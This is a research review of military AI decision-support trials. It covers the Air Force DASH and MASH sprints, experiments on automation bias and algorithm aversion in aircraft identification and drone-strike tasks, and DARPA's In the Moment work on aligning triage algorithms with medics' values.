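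The best tool matters because the Air Force would presumably buy only that one. But the Air Force would first have to test it again on new problems, because the score that got it chosen is likely to overstate how well it will do next time.

The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so human operators announced effects such as closed airfields and delays. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 was a failure to allow for cloud, which can blind an infrared seeker. A closed airfield tests whether a planner can change a route, but not whether the software still makes that error. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the fault.

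**Invented facts.** Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which are outputs a model makes up. Organisers monitored the output for them, but the Air Force didn't report how many plans they examined or how closely. A plan can also fail without invented facts. In Claude's example, the infrared weapon was real, but choosing it for a cloudy day was a mistake.

Henley writes that trust in the software rose steadily during the sprint, but the evidence is mainly the experience of one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen. She arrived sceptical and came to trust the system more after seeing outputs that she described as "about 80% solutions". Her trust could have been well calibrated if she looked for the missing 20% each time, or too high if she stopped looking. A record of what she did with good and bad plans would show which it was. Henley reports that the 711th Human Performance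 Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but the official accounts include no figures for trust or reliance.

### Combining the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. It joined the three decisions tested one at a time in 2025 into a single sequence. Separate tools from different companies suggested what to do about a target, matched forces to it and built a plan around them. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote an "orchestrator", a program that passes data from one tool to the next.

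Guardians, the members of the Space Force, took part as operators for the first time. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that they and the airmen also served as expert evaluators, looking for flaws in the software's reasoning and telling the developers who sat behind them. This arrangement can improve a tool quickly, but it is a less reliable way to grade one, because people who have spent a week shaping a tool may judge it more kindly than a stranger would.

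The figures from MASH come from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the tool, or roughly one every 8 to 12 minutes. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in MASH, said the volume and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week, but she gave no numbers. By then the developers had changed the tools and the crews had practised, so either could explain the improvement.

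Joining tools together also makes each tool's error rate more important. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects mistakes between steps, the whole sequence is right only 73% of the time. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Under the same assumptions, 13 tools that were each right 97% of the time would complete all the steps without an error only 67% of the time. A reviewer between steps could catch a mistake before it affected later ones, but every extra check takes time. Officials haven't published error rates for the sequence or said at which steps the operators checked the output.

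Another sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force Guardian leading the crew. Published descriptions of its task differ. A photo caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) mentions tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. An automatically generated summary on G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) lists its subject as positioning and sustaining forces, including assessing the enemy's possible counter-moves. Both could be accurate if the sprint tested several functions.

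The laboratory's software measured the July baseline runs and the runs with company tools in real time, and researchers analysed the operators' workload. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said that the work focused on game theory and that the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. On such problems, a single percentage of valid plans will mean less, because two competent graders may disagree about which plans are valid.

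The Air Force appears not to have published final data for any round. Officials called the 2025 figures initial, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July 2026 that analysis of MASH was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Nearly all the public numbers come from press releases or officers' remarks to reporters. The Air Force asked DefenseScoop not to name the companies in DASH 2, which makes it hard for outsiders to test the same tools.

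### Did human review improve the plans?

A human check is effective if people using the software do better than the software alone. The table shows which results the Air Force has published.

| Round | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run | Errors on par with people's, three times as many valid solutions | Decisions seven times faster, no error rate |
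| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, one tool 70% valid | No validity figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, best tool 97% valid | No validity figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | No figure | Five or six taskings in the same time, no validity figure |
| July 2026 sprint | Baseline runs, no figures | No figure | No figure |

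No round has a published validity figure for plans after human review, so none shows whether the check improved or worsened the plans. DASH 2 came close, because its final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software, but that comparison shows only whether the software is useful. Henley reports that the team measured speed, quantity and quality.

People using software were about seven times faster than people alone in DASH 1 and five or six times faster in MASH. In DASH 2, the software alone produced a batch of plans 120 times faster than staff did. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people account for most of the remaining time once the software is fast.

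There is some reason to hope that people use this time to catch many errors. In these sprints, people failed largely because they had too much to remember, and the software failed at least partly because nobody had given it information about the weather. Errors with such different causes are less likely to coincide. But a battle manager who forgets a jammer's range while writing a plan may also forget it while checking one, and she may be checking under the same stress.

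The Air Force uses the sprints mainly to learn what software to ask for, not to choose between these possibilities. Finney told DefenseScoop that the aim was to show that the process had improved rather than that one company's tool was better than another's. With little extra work, the Air Force could use the same events to test the possibilities too. Graders who didn't know where each plan came from could score the software's first recommendation and the plan that the crew finally submitted for the same problem, and the difference between the scores would show the effect of the crew's review.

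A single sprint might not provide enough cases. Distinguishing a 97% success rate from a 94% one takes about 750 plans in each condition by the usual statistical standards, or more than 37 hours of runs per condition at about 20 problems an hour. Scoring every plan before and after review would reduce the number of plans needed, because each plan would serve as its own comparison. But a tool that is right 97% of the time would still make less than one mistake in 20 problems on average, so the reviewers would have almost nothing to catch.

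Researchers could plant errors to get more cases, as some already do when they test reviewers. They would have to account for how this changes the reviewers' behavior, since a battle manager who sees a bad plan every few minutes will probably check more carefully than one who sees one twice a day.

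## Measuring whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice

Most experiments on how people use advice depend on deliberate errors in the advice. In the main studies with a military theme, half of the recommendations are wrong, so 12 trials contain about as many mistakes as 200 trials with a tool that is right 97% of the time. No armed force would field a system that is wrong so often, but the high error rate lets researchers see within minutes how each person responds to wrong advice.

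### Deciding before and after the advice

In the standard method, each participant decides twice. She first answers alone, then sees a recommendation that the experimenter has randomly made right or wrong, and either keeps her answer or changes it. If there are only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one.

Trials in which the AI agrees with the operator reveal little about reliance, because people rarely change their minds when an adviser agrees with them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments in which participants kept their answer about 98% of the time after the AI agreed. Trials with disagreement are the useful ones because they show whether the operator can tell good advice from bad.

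This method can pick up differences that a trust questionnaire misses. Kahn and colleagues asked West Point cadets and young members of the public whether they agreed with seven statements about AI, such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister", and combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 1. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The two groups also differed on individual statements despite their similar scores. Cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and useful, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way. After adjusting for other differences between participants, Kahn and colleagues found no sign that the trust score predicted who would follow wrong advice.

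Unlike ordinary work, the method requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. The medic with six casualties sees a finished list before she has ranked anyone herself. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before seeing an AI's recommendation might reduce overtrust. If they are right, the method makes people more careful than they would be at work, and its results will understate automation bias.

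### What the West Point cadets did

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from an earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised five times with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In the first five, some of the aircraft's features were only partly hidden, so a participant could still work out the answer. In the last five, one feature was often completely hidden.

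After participants gave their first answer, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" offered an identification. A sentence described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing that testing and training. In one of the nine conditions, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer stood.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants had a fair chance of spotting a mistake. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In a second analysis, which adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals for these adjusted rates don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the public).

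The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9% appears to be a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such rounds, and the paper's total is 516. About half of that advice was wrong, so the cadets' 20 errors come to about 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the public's 143 errors to about 18%. The adjusted figures are the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong.

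Even these figures don't give the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation, which is *c* in the break-even formula. A cadet who has already made the same mistake as the machine accepts its answer without changing her own, so she isn't counted as a case of automation bias. Suppose the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in the practice rounds. In about 258 rounds with wrong advice, they would have started with the machine's wrong answer in 59 and switched to it in 20, so they would have rejected it in about 69% of rounds. The public got only 52% of practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and the same calculation gives them a rejection rate of about 34%.

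These estimates are rough, and the cadets probably did worse under time pressure than in practice. But in both groups, most of the machine's mistakes would have got through because the person had independently made the same mistake, not because the machine had changed their mind. Better resistance to persuasion would not help in those cases.

The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. They changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). Neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect on the young public. These rates need some caution because the paper's summary statistics are about twice as high as the rates in its text, with cadets changing 14% of their answers after advice and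 the public 23%. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. In both sets of numbers, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) says that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, but the experiment had none, only the sentence about testing. That sentence didn't help cadets find the right answer, because the experimenters made advice right or wrong regardless of it. At work, an accurate description would help. If a supplier exaggerated how well it had tested a system, relying on the description would make the cadets easier to mislead.

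### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Algorithm aversion (rejecting right advice) can be as dangerous as automation bias (accepting wrong advice). Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner in 1988. They report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude from this that people were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to take good advice.

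The trial counts don't support either conclusion. The 44.4% represents 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds, but the advice was right in only about 258. If all 229 were genuine rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with right advice. Random guessing would be wrong in 50%, and the cadets were wrong in 23% of practice rounds. The public's figure has the same problem, since 718 cases out of roughly 796 would require an even higher share of wrong first answers.

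The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who rejected no advice, because they had already given the right answer and kept it after seeing advice that agreed. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, which would have left about 260 of the cadets' rounds rather than 516.

Cadets could reject correct advice only when their first answer was wrong. That would have happened in about 59 rounds if they did as well as in practice, or 129 if they were guessing. The paper's figures don't count about 29 of the rounds with correct advice as aversion, so presumably the cadets switched to the right answer in those. They would then have rejected good advice about half the time in the first case and more than three-quarters of the time in the second. Small errors in these estimates would change the rates a lot. Separating the trials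 by first answer would show the actual rate, but neither the paper nor its supplement does this.

The near-identical figures for cadets and the public therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI. If cadets were right more often at first, they had fewer chances to reject good advice, so a similar count could reflect a higher rate of aversion. The same reasoning strengthens the automation bias result, because bad advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer. Based again on the practice scores, wrong advice changed about 10% of the cadets' right answers and about 35% of the public's.

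### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the gap between cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and AI, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. But a broader index of knowledge, familiarity and experience didn't predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap remained after adjustment for that index. This counts slightly against AI education as the explanation, but it isn't decisive because most people with high scores were also cadets.

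The groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and 59% of these cadets were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. The cadets were 72% male and the public 43%. The public sample came from nine countries, including Russia and China, and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft from its shape doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the first answer, but the second depends on what people think of AI advice, which three years of using chatbots may have changed.

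The cadets were also volunteers. Of the 529 invited, 45% finished the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks. People who take part in an optional study may be more careful, or more interested in AI, than those who don't. To find out whether training explains the cadets' results, researchers would need to test similar cadets before and after it, or assign some of them to receive it later. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

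The results don't include errors of omission. When participants received no advice, the round ended, so Kahn and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone had come to depend on a prompt.

### Who changes their mind

The public sample came from a much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. As predicted, the chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, from 20% for those with the least to a peak of 25%, then down to 16% for those with the most.

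The fall at the top of the index is based on relatively few people. Scores in the sample range from 0 to 0.86, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or created one, so their curve shows how much people relied on advice but doesn't measure automation bias, which depends on whether they were right to rely on it. In a separate result, among people who had done badly in practice and then changed an answer, the share whose change was a correction rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. At 50%, changes create as many mistakes as they correct, whereas a share of 70% means people are telling good advice from bad at least some of the time.

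Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Neither result is necessarily a fault. If an operator can't see the aircraft's tail and a well-tested system can, she should probably defer to it, even though doing so will sometimes lead her to make a mistake.

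Trust questionnaires did help predict behaviour in this larger sample, where people with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to take its advice. Those above the midpoint also responded much more to the description of the system's testing, while those below it took little notice. A commander who publishes good test results might therefore persuade operators who already like AI but have little effect on sceptics.

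Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. The West Point results count against that assumption, at least for cadets, who were better at the task and harder to mislead.

### When people cannot check the advice

Holbrook and colleagues made checking much harder. Participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemy fighters or civilian allies and shown for 0.65 seconds. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and the robot commented on that answer. Finally, the participants chose to fire a missile or withdraw. Before the 12 trials began, the researchers showed them images of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and told them that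 sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. In fact, it processed nothing and disagreed with them in half of the trials, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults tested online did so 67.3% of the time. Decisions about the missile similarly went against the participant's first identification 61.9% of the time in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

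When the robot disagreed, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university summary, reports that first choices were right about 70% of the time and final choices about 50%, but omits that the paper's figures apply only to disagreements. People almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so the loss across all trials would be roughly half as large, about 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group.

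Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the accuracy figures support this. But the participants had reason to defer to the robot. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who reversed had been less confident than those who didn't. The robot had also agreed with participants in the practice trial. The online group rated the robot's ability at this task well above their own (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5). That belief was wrong, but participants couldn't find this out during the simulation because they never learned whether any decision had been right.

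Making the robot seem human had little effect on how often participants followed its advice. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen. Online, participants changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Participants' ratings of the robot's intelligence were a better predictor, and those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often.

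People were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so it was easier to talk them out of an attack than into one. That is less alarming than the reverse when an operator is approving strikes, but it offers no protection in triage, where a wrong recommendation may not look like a decision to harm anyone.

### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers are harder to recruit for experiments than students, and the main evidence about them is self-reported. For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a hypothetical war with a near-equal adversary, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology to estimate how much each affected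 trust.

Officers trusted a system more if it did non-lethal work such as gathering intelligence, if a human supervised it, and if it rarely misidentified targets. They also preferred systems that protected civilians and their own forces, helped the mission, and operated under international law. One officer wanted any strike system with no human to hold accountable to be more than 95% accurate.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. This could still be consistent with the caution seen among cadets at West Point, because a cadet can support fielding an imperfect system and still look closely at each recommendation it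 makes.

Lushenko's surveys can't show whether officers would check an AI recommendation closely, because they don't give officers one to accept or reject. An officer who says they want 95% accuracy might still approve every target within two seconds of seeing it. The surveys are more useful for predicting which systems officers will agree to use.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ less than they appear to because the studies calculate how often people changed their answers in different ways. Holbrook and colleagues give changed answers as a share of disagreements with the adviser, while the aircraft studies give them as a share of all trials with advice. When half of the advice is wrong and there are two possible answers, the adviser disagrees with participants about half the time, however skilled they are. If people change their answers only after a disagreement,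 doubling the aircraft figures makes them roughly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' figures. The table uses the higher rates from Kahn and colleagues' summary statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | First answers right | Changed answer when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 77% in practice | About 28% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young members of the public | 52% in practice | About 46% |
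| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | 53% in practice | About 46% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students | 72% | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 423 adults online | 65% | 67% |

Task difficulty explains part of the pattern, since people who understand a task less well have more reason to take advice. It can't explain all of it, because the students in the drone simulation were right far more often than the public in the aircraft task but still deferred to advice more often.

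Whether participants could check the advice better explains the difference between the two studies. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture and the guide contained enough information to determine the right answer. In the drone task, the evidence was no longer available, so participants had only a faint memory to weigh against the assessment of a robot that sounded confident and repeated that assessment before they fired. Neither study tested this explanation directly by giving the same people the same task with and without the evidence.

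The effect of stakes is hard to separate from other factors because neither team varied the stakes within an experiment. Participants in the drone simulation said they took it seriously, yet they deferred to the AI more often than people who were only identifying aircraft, so taking a task seriously doesn't seem to be enough to make people sceptical. Simulations also don't put anyone in danger, so these results may not apply to an operator who is under fire.

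The people tested in these experiments differ from military operators in ways that matter to armed forces. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a military sample, and they say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. They recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. The cadets are closer to the intended users, but they are students with no operational responsibility. None of these experiments includes operators who have used the same system for years and know where it tends to fail.

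A test that records only whether operators accept or reject advice also doesn't suit every task. Frame and colleagues (2023) studied how decision support systems affect people's thinking and performance when planning routes to gather intelligence. A planner can accept most of a recommended route and change one leg, so a researcher would have to score the finished route instead. A planner could also judge the advice well but perform poorly overall if the software takes up too much of her attention. In an experiment in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, people defending a simulated ship classified aircraft no more accurately with a support tool called CHEX than without it, and hostile aircraft hit the ship more often. The tool was one more thing to monitor. It didn't recommend actions, so the result isn't evidence of automation bias, but counting only accepted and rejected advice would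 miss this kind of drop in performance.

When there is no agreed right answer, the method can still measure whether advice influences operators, but not whether they make errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The options that spared more soldiers led to fewer deaths in total.

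After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice. The share was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21). The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and nobody reconsidered without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Tossell and colleagues also cannot count any of the changes as automation bias or correct use, because either label would require knowing how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth.

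## Battlefield triage, where experts disagree about the right choice

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can treat at once. Some questions in triage have right answers, such as whether an artery is bleeding, but the order of treatment often doesn't. Two competent medics can agree about every wound and still choose different patients, so a researcher can't count either choice as an error, just as Tossell and colleagues couldn't with the cadets' dilemma. DARPA's In the Moment programme and a small experiment at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works on defence, have studied what people want from an AI system in this situation.

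Better information would make these choices easier, but a medic who knew everyone's injuries would still have to decide where to go first. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (Tucker, 2026) describes a simulated pile-up with two dozen victims, where drones and four-legged robots from the University of Maryland located the injured and assessed their wounds before the medics went in. The Maryland team is a finalist in DARPA's Triage Challenge, a separate competition about finding and assessing casualties. The team's leader, Derek Paley, says some patients will live only if a medic reaches them within 10 minutes.

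### What "save the most lives" leaves open

A medic often can't tell which choice would save the most lives, which is the goal most people name first. Suppose her care would raise one patient's chance of survival from 40% to 70%, a gain of 0.3 lives. Beyond a wall there may be another casualty whose chance she could raise from 20% to 80%, a gain of 0.6. She should leave only if she has more than a 50% chance of finding that casualty in time, but she has to guess what that chance is.

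A medic's own safety also affects how many lives are saved. If crossing open ground carries a 10% risk of death, and she would otherwise survive to save four more people, the expected loss from crossing is half a life, including her own. A medic who stays behind cover may therefore be trying to save the most lives, although an observer could easily think she was just protecting herself.

Even when the odds are known, two choices can save the same number of people on average. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes six casualties arriving at a field hospital where the medic has one inexperienced helper. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or the medic can treat three, who would have a high chance, and leave the other three to the helper with a low chance. If those chances are 50%, 80% and 20%, three soldiers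 survive on average either way. Assuming the patients' outcomes are independent, treating everyone together carries an 11% chance that at most one survives and an 11% chance that at least five do, while splitting them up lowers both chances to about 6%. Hu and colleagues label the split the risk-averse choice, but the expected number of survivors can't show whether it is the better one.

Some medics don't accept a rule that counts only survivors. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measure an attribute called "volume of life". A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is badly hurt, if that saves more people. One who scores low may go to the worst-injured soldier first even though fewer will survive overall. Their "quality of life" attribute measures how much a medic favours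 patients who are likely to recover well enough to return to duty or daily life, which the rule leaves out.

In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme's first manager, Matt Turek, calls a decision difficult when it has no correct answer, trusted experts would choose differently, and the decision-maker faces time pressure, uncertain facts and conflicting values. This definition combines two kinds of disagreement. Medics who disagree about whether to search for more casualties may be making different guesses about how many there are, and good records from past attacks could show whose guess was better. Medics may also disagree about whether to treat a comrade before a stranger, which is a question of values that records could not settle. Software that copies a medic's preferences makes more sense for the second kind of disagreement,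 because in the first it might only copy a bad guess.

### Matching an algorithm to a medic

In the Moment tests whether people are more willing to hand a difficult decision to software that decides as they would. DARPA took the idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers there accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range that experts draw. DARPA similarly planned to check whether an algorithm's triage decisions fell within the range of trusted medics' decisions. This is a fairly weak requirement, since an algorithm could meet it with any choice that some trusted medic would make. The programme's later experiments also matched software to individuals.

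To do so, the researchers need a description of how each person decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results for four attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far a person prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far she prioritises patients according to how closely they are associated with her own unit.
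- **Personal safety** is how far she puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she already has.

The work begins with dilemmas. In an invented example, two soldiers have equally serious leg wounds and the medic can treat only one right away. Reed, from another unit, was shot while dragging a stranger to cover. Cole, from the medic's own unit, injured himself playing with a grenade.

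If she treats Reed first, she may have a strong merit focus or just no particular loyalty to her unit. Researchers need many more answers to tell which. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per person in each scenario. That was too many for their experiments, so they asked fewer and used a statistical smoothing method to turn the answers into a probability distribution. The distribution shows a person's usual tendency and how much she varies from it. Smoothing makes a small set of answers easier to use, but it doesn't add information about the person.

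The next step is to set an algorithm to match the profile. Kitware has a language model rate how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula then picks the option closest to the person's profile. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model might rate treating Reed at 0.9 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation, and treating Cole at 0.1 and 0.9. If the medic's profile is 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation, its straight-line distance is 0.14 from treating Reed and 0.99 from treating Cole, so the algorithm chooses Reed. For a colleague with a profile of 0.3 and 0.7, the distances are 0.85 and 0.28, so it chooses Cole. A medic who scores 0.5 on both is equally far from the two options, so the formula needs another rule to choose between them.

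Then the researchers compute an alignment score, which measures how closely the software's choices match the person's. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a set of similar dilemmas, it is

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p is the share of the medic's decisions that go to each option, q is the software's share, and m is the average of p and q. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the medic and the software never choose the same option. Suppose the medic treats the more deserving patient first in 8 dilemmas out of 10. Software that does so in all 10 has a divergence of 0.11, and software that does so in 2 has a divergence of 0.28.

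If a medic treats the more deserving patient first in 8 cases out of 10, software that does the same has a divergence of 0, which is a perfect match. But its two exceptions may be different from hers, in which case they disagree in 4 cases out of 10. A score of this kind measures whether the software has the same general tendency as the medic, so even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that they would agree about a particular casualty.

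Finally, the researchers show people decisions by different decision-makers and ask whom they would trust or delegate to. DARPA originally planned for triage professionals to do a blind comparison of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm given no information about anyone's attributes, and a human professional.

### What the military medics preferred

This only works if the software is adjustable, and early tests suggested that it was. Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert" (rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad). They labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute, then had language models choose between the answers. Without instructions, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 picked the "high" answer 49% of the time. When given a description of the attribute it was meant to show, it picked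 the matching answer 80% of the time for high settings and 76% for low ones.

Hu and colleagues improved this to 83% and 86% by sampling ten answers, five with the desired setting and five with its opposite, and counting the opposite ones as votes against. A smaller model, Falcon 7B, scored only 58% and 39% with the description alone and 47% and 49% with the voting. These models are now old, but McVay and colleagues report that alignment also worked with newer ones such as DeepSeek. In the 2024 test, researchers rather than medics decided which answers were right, so it shows only that the software could follow a description of a value.

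McVay and colleagues then tested the method on military medical personnel. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and the rest included nurses, paramedics, emergency medical technicians and physician assistants. McVay and colleagues report results for 64 of them and don't explain why they left out the other 11.

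Each participant first answered dilemmas that measured their attributes. The researchers then chose the available settings that best and worst matched that person, and showed the participant decisions by an aligned system, a misaligned one and the baseline. Participants rated their trust in each. They tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, both when the systems matched one attribute (r = .22) and when they matched several (r = .23), and both correlations were statistically significant.

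The correlations are also small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for, so alignment explained about 5% of the variation in trust. If the scores follow a bell curve, then for two ratings picked at random, the better-aligned system would have the higher trust rating only about 57% of the time. The study deliberately included badly matched systems, which probably made the correlation larger than it would be among systems that a supplier might actually offer. But some people rate everything higher than others do, which adds variation unrelated to the systems.

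Some raters score more generously than others, but direct choices between two systems avoid this problem, and the effect looks larger in those choices. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. McVay and colleagues don't specify how large a unit is, so the figure is hard to compare with results from other studies. Participants who were willing to delegate chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85% of forced choices.

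The 85% leaves out people who weren't willing to delegate, and McVay and colleagues don't report how many there were, so it doesn't mean that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions. DARPA had also planned to include a human professional for comparison, but the results don't include one, so they don't show whether medics would rather delegate to an aligned system or to a colleague.

Trust and delegation are also separate from patients' survival, which the study didn't measure. A medic might well prefer a system that matches her views about merit and loyalty but misreads one chest wound in five to one that reads every wound correctly but ranks patients in a way she dislikes. More of her patients might die as a result. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasts the programme's interest in human attributes with the AI field's usual attention to technical measures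 such as error rates. A medical service would need both kinds of measure before it let such a system decide.

Alignment could even weaken a human check on the system's decisions, because a reviewer who decides like the machine will probably share some of its mistakes. If both tend to stay with the current patient too long, the reviewer will see nothing wrong when the software recommends staying. Separating values from medical judgements would reduce this risk, but the decision to search or stay involves both.

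It is also unclear whom the software should match. Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide less experienced practitioners and help them treat more people quickly. McVay and colleagues' results suggest that people trust software that matches them personally. A new medic who decides differently from the expert might therefore have less trust in software modeled on the expert, even if it would help her patients more.

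People's responses to the dilemmas do seem to be related to how they behave outside a questionnaire. McVay and colleagues report that participants' attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated casualties in a more open virtual-reality scene, as well as their tagging and evacuation decisions, but don't give effect sizes. The programme's central claim is the title of a 2025 journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*.

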